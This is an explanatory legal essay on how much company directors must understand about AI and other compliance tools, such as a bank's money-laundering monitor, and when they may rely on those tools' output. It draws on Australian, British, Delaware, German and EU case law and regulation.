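# Directors' duty to understand and monitor the tools they rely on, and human accountability for automated decisions

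## Directors' duties and the tools that now do part of the work

Directors' duties are the legal obligations that members of a company's board owe to the company. Because directors control money and decisions that belong to the company, the law requires them to take care over what they decide and to monitor what the company does. For a long time, people did nearly all of the monitoring. Clerks checked ledgers, compliance staff read through transactions, and managers reported problems to their superiors. Software now does a good part of this work, though the duties still rest with the directors. Banks use it to flag payments that may be laundered money, and other companies use it to screen customers, sort complaints and shorten the papers that directors read before a meeting.

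### What a board does and what it hands on

Shareholders elect a board of directors, which is in charge of the company. In Delaware, the US state where many large American companies incorporate, the *General Corporation Law* requires a company's business to be "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". In practice, managers usually run large companies under the board's direction, because the board meets a limited number of times a year and many of its members are non-executive directors, who have no management job in the company. Such a board can realistically settle strategy, approve budgets and large purchases, appoint the chief executive, and monitor management's performance. The 2023 G20/OECD corporate governance principles also make the board responsible for overseeing risk management and the systems meant to keep the company within the law. Some countries split these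 functions between a supervisory board and a management board, but American, British and Australian companies normally have a single board.

Officers are the senior managers, such as the chief executive or the chief compliance officer. They work in the business every day, give instructions to staff and report to the board. One person can be both an officer and a director, as chief executives often are. Officers owe legal duties of their own, so the difference that matters for monitoring tools is mainly how closely each group sees them working. A chief compliance officer may look at the bank's monitoring system every morning, while a non-executive director may see one page about it each quarter.

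Boards have to delegate because ten people cannot approve every loan and read every complaint. But if responsibility passed along with the task, a board could shed all its duties by hiring enough staff, and shareholders would have nobody to hold to account. Andrew Bell, Chief Justice of New South Wales, explains the Australian rule in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the Corporations Act 2001, directors may delegate their powers to a committee, a fellow director, an employee or any other person. They are responsible for what the delegate does as if they had done it themselves, unless they had reasonable grounds to believe that the delegate was reliable and competent and would respect the duties that bind directors.

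### Care, oversight, judgment and the shareholders' lawsuit

The duty of care requires directors to act with the diligence a reasonable person would show in the same post. The Australian wording, which the legal scholar Andrew Godwin quotes in Law.asia's *AI and directors' duties*, ties the standard to the company's circumstances and to the director's particular office and responsibilities, so a bank's director and a family bakery's director are held to different standards. In Delaware, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, directors need to review only the information that is material to a decision, but they must review it critically. Delaware courts step in only for gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful director would do, and even then a company's charter can free its directors from paying damages.

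The duty of oversight requires directors to set up a system that reports serious risks to the board, and to act on those reports. The duty of care mostly concerns decisions, while oversight also covers the long periods when the board is not deciding anything and something may be going wrong in the company. Lawyers disagree about where the duty of oversight belongs. The OECD treats sound compliance systems as part of acting with care. In Delaware, the obligation to make a good-faith effort to monitor compliance falls under the duty of loyalty, which is the duty to put the company's interests first. The classification affects whether directors can be made to pay damages, because a charter clause can protect them from liability for carelessness but not for disloyalty. The case law makes it hard for shareholders to prove that poor oversight amounted to disloyalty.

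Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess an informed decision that directors made in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. Shareholders want companies to take sensible risks, and directors who expected a lawsuit after every failure would avoid them. But the rule applies only if the directors actually made a judgment, and Bell points out that the Australian version covers only decisions the director consciously made. The rule may well protect a board that compared two monitoring systems and chose the worse one, but it does not protect a board that never discussed the subject.

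A derivative suit is a claim that shareholders bring on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. If a director harms the company, the right to sue belongs to the company, and the board controls that right. Open Casebook's *Derivative Litigation* (2025) explains that the other directors may hesitate to investigate a colleague. Shareholders can therefore press the claim themselves, and in Delaware they can also ask to see the company's books and records. Skadden's *In the name of the company when stockholders interfere* (2022) describes shareholders competing for control of such litigation, with some companies receiving more than a dozen requests for records. Through these requests, board minutes about a monitoring tool, or the absence of any, can become evidence.

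### One payment through a bank's monitoring system

A compliance tool is software, with or without AI, that does part of the work of keeping a company within the law. The law professor Pierluigi Matera, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, lists compliance monitoring, the detection of anomalies, cybersecurity surveillance, financial screening and the filtering of internal complaints among the jobs that companies now give to AI. Money-laundering monitoring is a good one to look at closely, because US regulators have published the manual that their bank examiners use. The manual is the work of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, and its chapter on suspicious activity, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, goes through the process stage by stage. (BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US statute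 on the subject.)

Suppose the owner of a small furniture shop wires $46,000 to a foreign company she has never paid before. Over the previous two weeks, she has made five cash deposits of $9,200 each.

The bank's core processing system, which keeps the accounts, first sends the monitoring system the payment's amount, date, sender, recipient and destination, and it does the same for the cash deposits. If this feed leaves out the destination country for one type of transfer, every rule about risky countries stops working for that type, quite possibly without any error message.

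Next the software compares the payment with what it has on file. A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance. One common condition looks for cash deposits that are each below $10,000, the level above which US banks must report cash transactions, but that add up to a large sum within a couple of weeks. The shopkeeper's deposits meet this condition. Adaptive systems also compare her activity with her own past behaviour or with a group of similar businesses. Past behaviour alone can mislead. The FFIEC gives the example of a check-cashing business that deposits large amounts of currency, when such a business would normally withdraw currency to pay its customers. If it has always done this, the deposits look normal against its own history. Many tools then combine these comparisons into a single score for how suspicious the payment looks.

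If a payment's score is above a set threshold, the tool raises an alert, which flags the case for attention. No one at the bank will ever look at the payments that score below it. The people who choose the threshold can choose badly. A filter that reacts only to more than $10,000 of cash in one day would miss the shopkeeper's deposits, a gap the manual warns about. Banks may also be tempted to raise the threshold when investigators fall behind, because that costs less than hiring more of them. The FFIEC tells examiners that banks should not tailor the volume of alerts solely to the number of existing staff.

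If the payment produces an alert, a human investigator reviews what the bank knows about the customer, the account's history and perhaps news reports. There may be an innocent explanation. For example, the shopkeeper might have held a closing-down sale and be settling with a supplier. The investigator writes down a conclusion and recommends for or against a report, and an authorised person or committee then decides. The FFIEC calls this "an inherently subjective judgment", and examiners concentrate on whether the bank has a sound process for making it. In its manual, the FFIEC still tells banks to record their reasons for not reporting. Under newer guidance from US regulators, published by NCUA (2025), the credit union regulator, banks may record those reasons but do not have to, and a short statement is usually enough. A director who later wants to know why staff closed an alert may therefore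 find only a one-line explanation or none.

In the last step, the bank electronically files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, and it must not tell the customer. It has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, starting when its review gives it reason to suspect the payment. An alert alone does not start this period, so a slow review delays everything after it. Management must also notify the board or a board committee that the bank has filed reports, for which a summary or table is enough.

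The directors may learn about this chain only from a table of totals. The table omits payments that scored just under the threshold and payments that an overworked investigator closed too quickly. Matera has this kind of worry about AI in oversight, because the tool helps determine which risks reach the board.

Recall and precision describe how well such a tool works. Recall is the share of real cases that the tool flags, in this case the share of payments carrying criminal money that set off an alert. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, in this case the share of alerts that concern criminal money rather than, for example, a shop's closing-down sale. Lowering the threshold for an alert usually improves recall but reduces precision, because the tool catches more launderers but also flags more legitimate payments. Precision is much easier to observe, since staff look at every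 alert and almost never look at the payments that raised none. Even so, staff often do not know whether an alert was real, because confirming that a crime took place is a job for law enforcement, not the bank. In practice, a bank often counts an alert as real if it led to a report.

Drift is a loss of accuracy caused by changes in the data or the world since the tool was built or tested. Money launderers might give up cash and start using instant transfers between newly opened accounts. The bank might buy a rival whose customers behave differently, or change a code in its core system. In each case, the monitoring tool runs exactly as before but catches less laundering. Measuring the loss requires a proper test.

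### Governance of AI and governance with AI

The bank uses its monitoring system in its operations, but directors also use AI themselves, for instance to summarise a long board paper or to compare the company with its competitors. Bell distinguishes these two uses at the start of the lecture and credits Godwin with the labels. "Governance of artificial intelligence" means supervising the systems on which the business runs, and "governance with artificial intelligence" means using such systems to do the board's own work.

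The monitoring system and the summary raise different legal problems. Directors supervise the monitoring system only indirectly, because other people chose and operate it, so the issue is whether the board took enough interest in it. Directors use the summary themselves, which raises the question of whether their judgment was still their own. Bell's lecture is mainly about the second problem, but Bell also expects familiarity with the company's operational AI to become an increasingly important part of any director's duty of care. Godwin goes further and thinks it increasingly likely that the duty will in some circumstances require directors to use AI.

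A director may rely on both kinds of tool at once. For example, the bank's compliance team might send the board forty pages on the monitoring system, including a paragraph on page 31 about a sudden fall in alerts, and a director might read only a chatbot's half-page summary. The monitoring tool may have missed the payments, and the summary may have left out the paragraph from which the director would have learned this.

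### Why the software cannot answer for itself

A company is a legal person, though not a human one, and can own property, owe duties, sue, and pay a fine. Software is not a legal person, so it has no property a court could take and no licence it could lose. A bank therefore cannot shift the blame to its monitoring system for missing a payment, because the system is the bank's own equipment.

Software cannot sit on the board either. Under section 201B(1) of Australia's Corporations Act, only an individual aged 18 or over can become a director. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Who can be a director* explains that this also rules out bodies corporate, so a company cannot be appointed even though it is a legal person. It seems, then, that a law making AI systems legal persons would not by itself make them eligible. The Delaware Code also requires every director to be a "natural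 person". A bill in Ohio would explicitly bar AI systems from serving as directors or officers and from any form of legal personhood; the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page showed it in committee in April 2026.

Bell also considers whether an AI system could be a "shadow director". Australian law can treat someone as a shadow director, with a director's duties, if the board is in the habit of following that person's instructions. This can include a company, which is legally a person, but not an AI system, which isn't. For the same reason, the power to delegate to "any other person" does not cover software. Bell asks why a bot with real influence over a company should escape the standards that apply to people with the same influence, but acknowledges the practical difficulty of holding it to account.

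In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, announced that it had appointed an algorithm called Vital to its board. Vital was never legally a director and had no vote. But the firm's managing director said the board had agreed not to make positive investment decisions "without corroboration by Vital", which Bell regards as close to a veto. If Vital had corroborated an investment that proved disastrous, the directors would have had to explain it.

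Similarly, if a human analyst had missed the furniture shop payment, the compliance officer could have asked why, trained the analyst further, or in a bad case dismissed them. None of this works on a program. That leaves the people who chose the tool, the people who set its threshold and staffed the review, and the directors who received the table of totals. What must they do when a program does the monitoring?

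## How much a director must understand about a tool

How much a director must know about a program depends on where the company is and what kind of claim someone brings. British and Australian courts ask whether the director took reasonable care. In Delaware, when shareholders sue over poor oversight, courts ask whether the director acted in bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. In some industries, the European Union requires directors to learn about their company's technology.

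### Reasonable care

The main British and Australian cases on what directors must understand concern traders and accounts, but they apply fairly well to software because the directors in each case depended on work they could not easily inspect.

Barings was a London merchant bank that collapsed in February 1995, after Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, lost more than £800 million on unauthorised trades. Leeson had reported large profits from buying futures contracts on one exchange and selling the same contracts on another for slightly more, which should have carried almost no risk. He also ran the office that settled the trades, which let him hide the losses. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), Mr Justice Jonathan Parker disqualified three of the bank's former directors from running companies. He held that directors have a continuing duty, both as a group and individually, to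 acquire and keep enough knowledge of the business to do their jobs. They may delegate work and trust their subordinates to a reasonable extent, but they must still supervise that work, and how closely they must do so depends on the facts and on the director's role.

Any of these directors who understood roughly how the business made its money would have wondered how it could make so much with almost no risk. Nobody expected them to trade futures themselves. A director ought to ask a similar question when a vendor promises that a new monitoring system will cut alerts by 70% and miss nothing, and doesn't need to know any statistics to ask it.

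Section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 now sets the general standard in British law. Directors must be as careful as a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge, skill and experience expected of anyone in that job, plus any extra knowledge the particular director has. A bank director who used to build fraud-detection models must therefore use that expertise, and the other directors cannot use their lack of it as an excuse.

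The Australian case *Daniels v Anderson* (1995) arose after a young foreign-exchange manager at AWA, an electronics company, lost about A$50 million while appearing to make a profit. The New South Wales Court of Appeal held that directors must take reasonable steps to be able to guide and monitor management. They must learn the fundamentals of the business and keep up with what the company is doing, but the court did not expect them to inspect daily operations. Ignorance does not protect a director who failed to inquire. The court held the chief executive liable in negligence but not the non-executive directors, because neither management nor the auditors had told them how weak the controls were.

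In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, sued the directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group. Centro's annual accounts listed well over a billion dollars of debt as long-term when it was due within a year. The directors knew about the debts but relied on management and the auditor to classify them correctly. Justice John Middleton held that each director had to read the accounts, understand them well enough to compare them with what he already knew, and ask about anything that did not match.

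*Healey* is only a limited guide to software, because Australian law requires the directors themselves to approve the accounts, and no similar law requires them to approve the settings of a monitoring tool. But the kind of reading Middleton described applies easily to software. Suppose a director knows that the bank has just bought a rival with many overseas customers, and then reads that money-laundering alerts have fallen. The director needs no technical training to notice that those facts do not fit together.

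### Why the court cleared Star's non-executive directors

*ASIC v Bekier* [2026] FCA 196 is the most recent of these cases and the most relevant to compliance tools, because it concerns money laundering. Star Entertainment runs casinos in Australia. Suncity, its largest junket (a business that brings in wealthy gamblers), accounted for about A$5.9 billion of turnover in the 2019 financial year despite reports of criminal links. Star also let customers draw gambling money with China UnionPay cards, which UnionPay prohibited, and disguised the transactions as hotel and other expenses.

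ASIC sued 11 directors and officers of Star Entertainment, two of whom admitted breaches before the trial. On 5 March 2026, Justice Michael Lee found that two more had breached their duty of care: Matthias Bekier, the chief executive, and Paula Martin, who was simultaneously general counsel, company secretary and chief legal and risk officer (ASIC, *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, 2026). Lee dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors.

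One finding against Bekier was a failure to deal properly with a 2018 report by the accounting firm KPMG, which found deficiencies in Star's processes for managing money-laundering risk. A chief executive who received a test report showing that a monitoring tool misses half its cases would be in much the same position. Martin's failures were mostly failures to pass information on. *ASIC v Bekier*, a legal alert from the New South Wales government's lawyers, the Crown Solicitor's Office, explains that a general counsel's client is the company, not the chief executive. Martin, the general counsel, had access to the board, so telling only Bekier about the risks was not enough.

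The non-executive directors won mainly because they did not know enough to arouse suspicion. This was partly because the executives had kept important matters from them. Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*, a law firm's analysis of the judgment, sets out the test at paragraphs 365 and 367. A non-executive director may rely on management without checking its information, unless the director knows something that arouses suspicion or would arouse the suspicion of a prudent person, in which case the director must inquire. The court expects "a level of scrutiny as befits supervision", not the involvement of someone who runs the operation.

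ASIC also weakened its own case, and might have proved more if its allegations had been more modest. In several places it alleged that a reasonable director would have taken drastic action, such as ending the junket arrangements, where Lee thought a milder response would have been reasonable. It also relied on dangers that were obvious only in hindsight.

The judgment did not amount to approval of the board. Lee wrote of a "sense of disquiet" at minutes that showed little sustained questioning about obvious risks. He rejected the directors' argument that nobody could reasonably expect them to read such bulky papers in full, and added that an AI summary would not have excused them either. So under the test, a director cannot avoid suspicion by not reading the papers that would raise it.

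The court later fined Bekier A$700,000 and disqualified him from managing companies for six years. It fined Martin A$400,000 and disqualified her for seven years. According to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026), both filed appeals on 14 July 2026, so the findings against them may change. ASIC decided not to appeal over the non-executive directors.

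### Bad faith in Delaware

Delaware's doctrine takes its name from Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million to settle accusations that it had paid doctors for referring patients. In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement of the shareholders' lawsuit and described when directors might be liable for failing to notice such misconduct. The state's Supreme Court adopted the approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Shareholders must show either that the directors utterly failed to set up any system for reporting and control, or that they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring red flags. Both grounds require bad faith, which means the directors must have known that they were not doing their job, so even gross negligence is not enough.

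*Stone* shows how much a board can miss without being liable. AmSouth, an American bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to file suspicious activity reports, the same reports that a payment-monitoring tool exists to produce. But the directors had appointed a compliance officer, staffed a compliance department and received regular reports, and no red flags had reached them. The court held that the bank's failure did not prove the directors' bad faith, and the claim failed. (Matera's post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog describes liability in *Stone* as turning on a failure to respond to repeated violations, which is misleading, since nobody was held liable.)

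For years almost every such claim failed, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) improved shareholders' prospects. In 2015, products from the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* recounts the shareholder's allegations that the board had no committee or other structure for supervising food safety, and that its minutes gave no detail of any discussion of it. The directors had seen no warning signs, but this did not protect them because they had no system for receiving any. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the complaint supported an inference that the board had "failed to implement any system to monitor Blue Bell's food safety" (quoted in Pusey, 2019, *Stockholder Suit Against Blue Bell Revived*).

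Food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell, a phrase lawyers took from the case, because a company that makes only ice cream cannot survive selling ice cream that kills people. Money laundering is hardly a side issue for a bank either. But the *Marchand* ruling only let the lawsuit proceed and did not find that the directors had broken their duty. The trial ended in late March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said the directors would very probably win, although their testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court.

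Two Boeing rulings that Judge Morgan Zurn made five years apart show what a board gains by setting up regular reports. The earlier case followed two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people, and Zurn let the claim proceed in 2021. MoFo's *Red Flags Everywhere!* summarises the allegations that Boeing's board had no formal system for monitoring safety and that management did not regularly bring safety problems to the directors. Occasional updates at management's discretion were not enough for a risk of this kind.

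Then in January 2024 a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet at about 15,000 feet, because workers had removed four bolts during a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. By this time two board committees supervised safety and the directors discussed it at every meeting. The shareholders had drawn 95 pages of alleged red flags from the safety reports. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) reports Zurn's objection that this risked turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty".

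In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden draw a demanding test for red flags from the ruling. The directors must have seen the warning. It must have made the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty, and it must concern misconduct similar to what later caused the harm. Routine business risks do not qualify. Not all judges on the same court seem this strict. In a 2025 case about Regions Bank, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick let a claim proceed against directors who had responded to a legal violation but had taken a year and a half to end it, apparently while they looked for ways to replace the revenue it brought in.

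*McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty of oversight to officers. An officer has to watch only his or her own area and report red flags upward, and shareholders must prove bad faith, as they must with directors. The ruling probably matters more for the monitoring of tools than anything the courts have said about boards. Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight* singles out the officers in charge of compliance, technology and data, who are the people most likely to know when a system has stopped working. Shareholders are using the ruling. In January 2026 the court found viable claims against both directors and senior officers over ignored warnings of sexual misconduct, according to Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026).

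No Delaware court seems to have applied any of this to AI yet. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) found no ruling on an AI oversight claim as of 14 May 2026, and *Operational AI Washing*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Akerman, found no final decision. The August 2026 Boeing ruling was about bolts and paperwork. Any account of what *Caremark* requires of a board that uses AI is therefore a prediction based on cases about ice cream, aircraft and banks.

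### A board that asked for nothing in three years

Imagine a bank whose board approves an AI system for monitoring payments after a one-hour presentation by the vendor. Over the next three years, the directors receive a quarterly table showing how many suspicious activity reports the bank has filed. They never ask how much money laundering the system misses, and nobody tells them. In the second year, an update to the bank's core software stops one type of foreign transfer from reaching the tool, and the number of reports falls by a third. A regulator later finds the gap and fines the bank.

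Under the Australian duty of care, the directors can probably defend the purchase itself. It was a decision, so the business judgment rule may protect it even if the vendor oversold the product. The three years afterwards are harder to defend because the directors made no decision in that time for the rule to protect. Their best argument, from *Bekier*, is that they could leave the matter to management because they had a competent compliance team and no reason for suspicion.

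*Bekier* allows directors to trust information and advice, but these directors had received no information about whether the tool worked. If the compliance officer had told them each year that tests were satisfactory, they could have relied on that. Hearing nothing about the subject looks more like the ignorance that the court refused to excuse in *Daniels*. The duty covers only reasonably practicable precautions, but asking for one report a year takes almost no effort. The table also showed that the bank's suspicious activity reports had fallen by a third with no fall in its business, which ought to make a careful reader ask why.

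An Australian court could well find a breach on these facts. If the number of reports had stayed level, the case would be much weaker, and ASIC would probably do better to pursue the executives. A chief compliance officer who knew about the broken feed and kept quiet would be in a position close to Martin's.

In Delaware the directors would probably escape liability. They had a compliance department and a quarterly table, similar to what AmSouth's board had in *Stone*. The shareholders' most useful precedent would be a 2025 ruling about Teligent, a drug maker. Potter Anderson's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner et al* reports that the court let the claim proceed because the board had left management to decide whether to tell it about central compliance risks, which falls short of the minimum under *Caremark*. The shareholders would say that the bank's board had likewise left management to decide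 whether to report on the performance of its main defence against money laundering. The directors would reply that the table, though thin, came every quarter and did not depend on management's discretion.

The shareholders would have a weaker claim based on red flags, because they would have to show that the directors noticed the fall, understood that it pointed to a failure, and consciously did nothing. Directors who only skimmed the table were careless, which isn't bad faith. But if the compliance officer had emailed the audit committee in the second year to say that transfers were bypassing the system, and the committee had put off the repair for 18 months to save money, the case would start to look like Regions Bank.

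### Rules that demand knowledge outright

Some EU rules require directors to understand technology risks whether or not anyone sues. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Article 5 makes the management body, which in most companies means the board, ultimately responsible for managing information and communication technology risks. Its members must "actively keep up to date with sufficient knowledge and skills" to understand and assess those risks and their effect on the firm's operations, including through regular training in proportion to the risk.

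If the invented bank were in Frankfurt, its supervisor could ask the directors what training they had taken and what they knew about the monitoring system, without having to prove bad faith. But DORA is about technology risk, such as systems that break down or lose data. The broken feed fits that description well, while a badly chosen alert threshold in a system that otherwise works may not.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers a wider range of industries, including energy, transport and health. Under Article 20, management bodies must approve their company's cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out, and national law must make it possible to hold them liable for infringements. Their members must also take training in identifying risks and assessing how the company manages them. NIS2 takes effect through national laws, which governments had to pass by 17 October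 2024. Many were late, so a director has to look up the national version. For banks and other financial firms, DORA replaces the directive's rules on risk management.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, originally required companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff and others operating the systems for them had enough AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and the Commission itself to encourage literacy, and the EU has since amended the Act. Many guides still quote the 2024 wording, so a company should check its training programme against the current consolidated text. Even the original wording was a weak basis for claims against directors, because it concerned the people who operate and use AI for the company and did not mention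 boards.

The most precise of these rules is RTS 6, a 2017 regulation that has applied since 3 January 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 2 requires a firm's compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how its trading algorithms work and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge. Article 9 requires the firm to review its systems every year and produce a validation report, which senior management must approve. RTS 6 does not cover money-laundering monitors, but other companies could copy its division of work. Technicians would know the system in detail, while compliance staff would understand it in general and be able to tell when an explanation makes no sense.

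### Proof, stewardship and the part-time director

Matera argues that AI changes how directors prove they met Delaware's legal standard, but not the standard itself. Matera says a board must at least understand where the company uses AI systems to handle risk and why those systems matter, but does not need to master machine learning. If something goes wrong, the court will look for evidence of a genuine effort, such as regular reports, reviews of how the system performs, and minutes that record a real discussion. Matera adds on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that an AI system can itself become mission-critical if a company depends on it to obey the law.

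The 2026 Boeing ruling supports Matera on the standard, since Zurn insisted that even a flawed effort is very different from a conscious disregard of duty. The ruling also eases a worry that follows from the thesis, which is that detailed reports on a tool will contain bad news that shareholders may later obtain and quote in a lawsuit. Boeing's shareholders did this for 95 pages and lost, so boards now have less reason to fear asking for a tool's failure rate.

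But Matera also writes that *Caremark* requires a good-faith effort to "design, validate, and supervise" these systems, which probably goes further than the cases do. A board that heard from its compliance officer every quarter but didn't know what validation was might well satisfy Zurn. Much of Matera's advice is good management that a Delaware court would welcome but not require.

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, start from the business judgment rule instead. They argue that courts defer to directors on the assumption that directors make their own decisions, even the bad ones. If a decision came from a system that none of the directors understood or questioned, little human judgment is left to defer to. They therefore want deference to depend on "demonstrable stewardship", meaning that the board should be able to point to records of its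 deliberations, a procedure for escalating unusual results, and its own structured review of the company's AI.

They ask that directors or an adviser understand a system well enough to judge whether it fits the company's aims and legal obligations, but they do not ask directors to read code. They also describe three ways a board can fail. "Procedural neglect" means that the necessary structures and documents are missing. "Epistemic abdication" means that directors never question how a system works or where its limits are, for instance because they accept whatever the vendor tells them. "Structural complicity" means knowingly tolerating a dangerous system. The invented bank's board is guilty of neglect and abdication, though nothing suggests complicity.

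Montagnani and Passador also worry that oversight will turn into paperwork. They borrow the phrase "rituals of verification" from Michael Power, a scholar of auditing, to describe checklists and audit trails that satisfy a regulator even though nobody in the boardroom understands the system. For example, a committee might receive a 60-page validation report each year and do no more than record in its minutes that it noted the report.

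Their own proposal is open to the same objection, because a court sees stewardship mainly through documents. Looking for signs that the documents led to changes would partly answer the objection. Larkin and colleagues mention that Boeing's board had agreed to slow production for quality and safety, which cost the company money. Similarly, if a director asked why recall had fallen and the bank then lowered its alert threshold and hired four more investigators, that is much stronger evidence of oversight than a signature.

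Others object that part-time directors can't keep up. Bell cites a 2025 PwC survey of 638 directors in the United States, in which 38% believed their boards received too little education about AI, and 43% said their main concern about AI was the pace of change. Bell also remarks that even the people who design these systems apparently do not understand much of how the systems work. If the law demanded real technical knowledge, companies might fill their boards with engineers who know little about lending or customers, and good candidates might refuse the job.

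This is a sound argument against requiring mastery, but neither these courts nor these scholars require it. The directors of Barings failed because they did not ask how a safe business could be so profitable, not because they lacked mathematics. The more serious difficulty is that a director who hears that recall is 80% usually cannot tell whether the test was any good. The director depends on the person who ran it, much as Centro's directors depended on their accountants. But the director can at least find out who ran the test, whether that person had also built or sold the tool, and what they would have counted as a failure.

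No statute or judgment lists what a director must know about a compliance tool. Taken together, though, the cases and rules suggest that a director of a company that depends on one should be able to explain, in ordinary language and without notes:

- what job the tool does, and which law the company might break if it stopped working
- what information goes into it, and which customers, products or transactions it does not see
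- roughly how it decides what to flag, and who chose the threshold
- how many real cases it probably misses, and how the company arrived at that estimate
- who last tested it, when, and whether that person was independent of the people who built or sold it
- what has changed since then in the company, its customers or the tool itself
- which officer answers for it, and what that officer must report to the board without waiting for a request
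- what the board did the last time it received bad news about the tool

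## When a director may rely on a tool's output

Even a director who can explain all this will have taken most of it on trust, because other people chose the threshold and ran the tests. The law permits this within limits. A reliance defence protects a director who reasonably trusted information or advice from a competent person. Legislators and judges created these defences with human advisers in mind, and it isn't clear how far they apply to software.

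Suppose money-laundering alerts at the invented bank have fallen by a fifth in six months, and the board is voting on whether to pay for an outside investigation. Three directors vote against it. Anna gave the monthly totals to a chatbot, which answered that the fall was seasonal. Ben read a report in which the chief compliance officer, who had used AI to analyse the alerts and draft the text, concluded that nothing was wrong. Carla trusted a letter in which the vendor said its tool catches 95% of suspicious payments. In fact, a broken data feed caused the fall.

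### The defence in Australia, Delaware and Germany

Australia has two provisions on the subject, which Byrne dates to 1999. Section 190 of the Corporations Act limits directors' responsibility for what a delegate does when they delegate powers under section 198D. Under section 189, a court must treat a director's reliance on information or advice as reasonable if the director meets the section's conditions, unless someone proves otherwise. Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on certain sources.

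Germany has no such statute, but its Federal Court of Justice set conditions for reliance in the *ISION* case of 2011. *Ownership and Trust* (Langenbucher, 2025) recounts the facts. An executive board had raised capital through a scheme suggested by a member of the company's supervisory board, who was also a partner in the law firm working on it. The courts later declared the scheme illegal, and the executives said they had relied on the lawyer. The Federal Court rejected this defence because the board bears the risk of misunderstanding the law, even if none of its members is a lawyer.

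| | Australia, section 189 | Delaware, section 141(e) | Germany, *ISION* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the information | An employee, officer, fellow director, professional adviser or expert, or a board committee on which the director did not serve | The company's records, officers, employees or board committees, or "any other person" | An independent professional adviser |
| Grounds for trust | For employees and experts, reasonable grounds to believe in their competence; for officers, directors and committees, a matter within their authority | For outsiders, a reasonable belief in their expertise, and reasonable care in choosing them | Expertise in the question, a full account of the facts and the necessary documents |
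| What the director must do | Act in good faith and make an independent assessment | Act in good faith | Check carefully that the advice is plausible |

Sections 189 and 141(e) protect only directors. A chief compliance officer who relies on the monitoring tool must therefore justify that reliance under an officer's ordinary duties.

### Who supplied the information

Anna's source does not fit any column of the table. Bell points out that under section 189, the expert must be a person who gave or prepared the advice. The company behind the chatbot does not qualify, even though it is a legal person and knows a great deal about AI, because nobody there has seen Anna's question and she has no reasonable grounds for thinking the company is an expert on this bank's alerts. Section 190 does not help her either, because directors have no power to delegate to software.

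This does not automatically put Anna in breach of duty, but she loses a presumption and must persuade the court that a reasonable director might have done the same. She would probably fail, because so much was at stake and the source was so casual. Asking the chatbot only what "structuring" means in a money-laundering report would have been unobjectionable.

Delaware law may protect directors who rely on some tool output, because it covers reliance on "the records of the corporation" without mentioning a person. For example, a director who relies on the alert log from a bank's monitoring system has a decent argument that the log is a company record. That argument seems to be untested, and it would hardly cover an answer that a director got from a chatbot on her own phone.

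Anna could also call the chatbot a technical aid, like a calculator. *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (Langenbucher, 2024) notes that neither Delaware nor German law sets special duties for directors who use machines to inform themselves. The law assumes that the decision is still theirs, provided the machine is of normal quality and they use it properly. But the paper doubts that AI belongs with either calculators or human experts. The law manages the risk of faulty machines through quality requirements and the risk of mistaken experts through critical discussion. A director who suspects that an expert's data do not suit the company can ask whether this would change the advice, and can expect an explanation of causes, whereas a predictive model finds correlations. A list of the variables the model used and their weights will not help if the variables look convincing and the error is somewhere else.

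Ben is in a much better position because his source is an officer and the bank's alerts are within that officer's authority. His reliance depends on whether the report was really the officer's own. Section 198D does not allow a delegate to pass the power to AI, and Bell leaves open whether a delegate who simply has AI do the work has in substance done so.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the chief executive of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, recommended a merger to the board in a 20-minute talk without having read the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the talk did not count as a report under section 141(e) because he knew too little about the agreement. A compliance officer who forwards a chatbot's analysis without reading it has done much the same. If the officer checked the figures and adopted the conclusion, the use of AI should make no difference.

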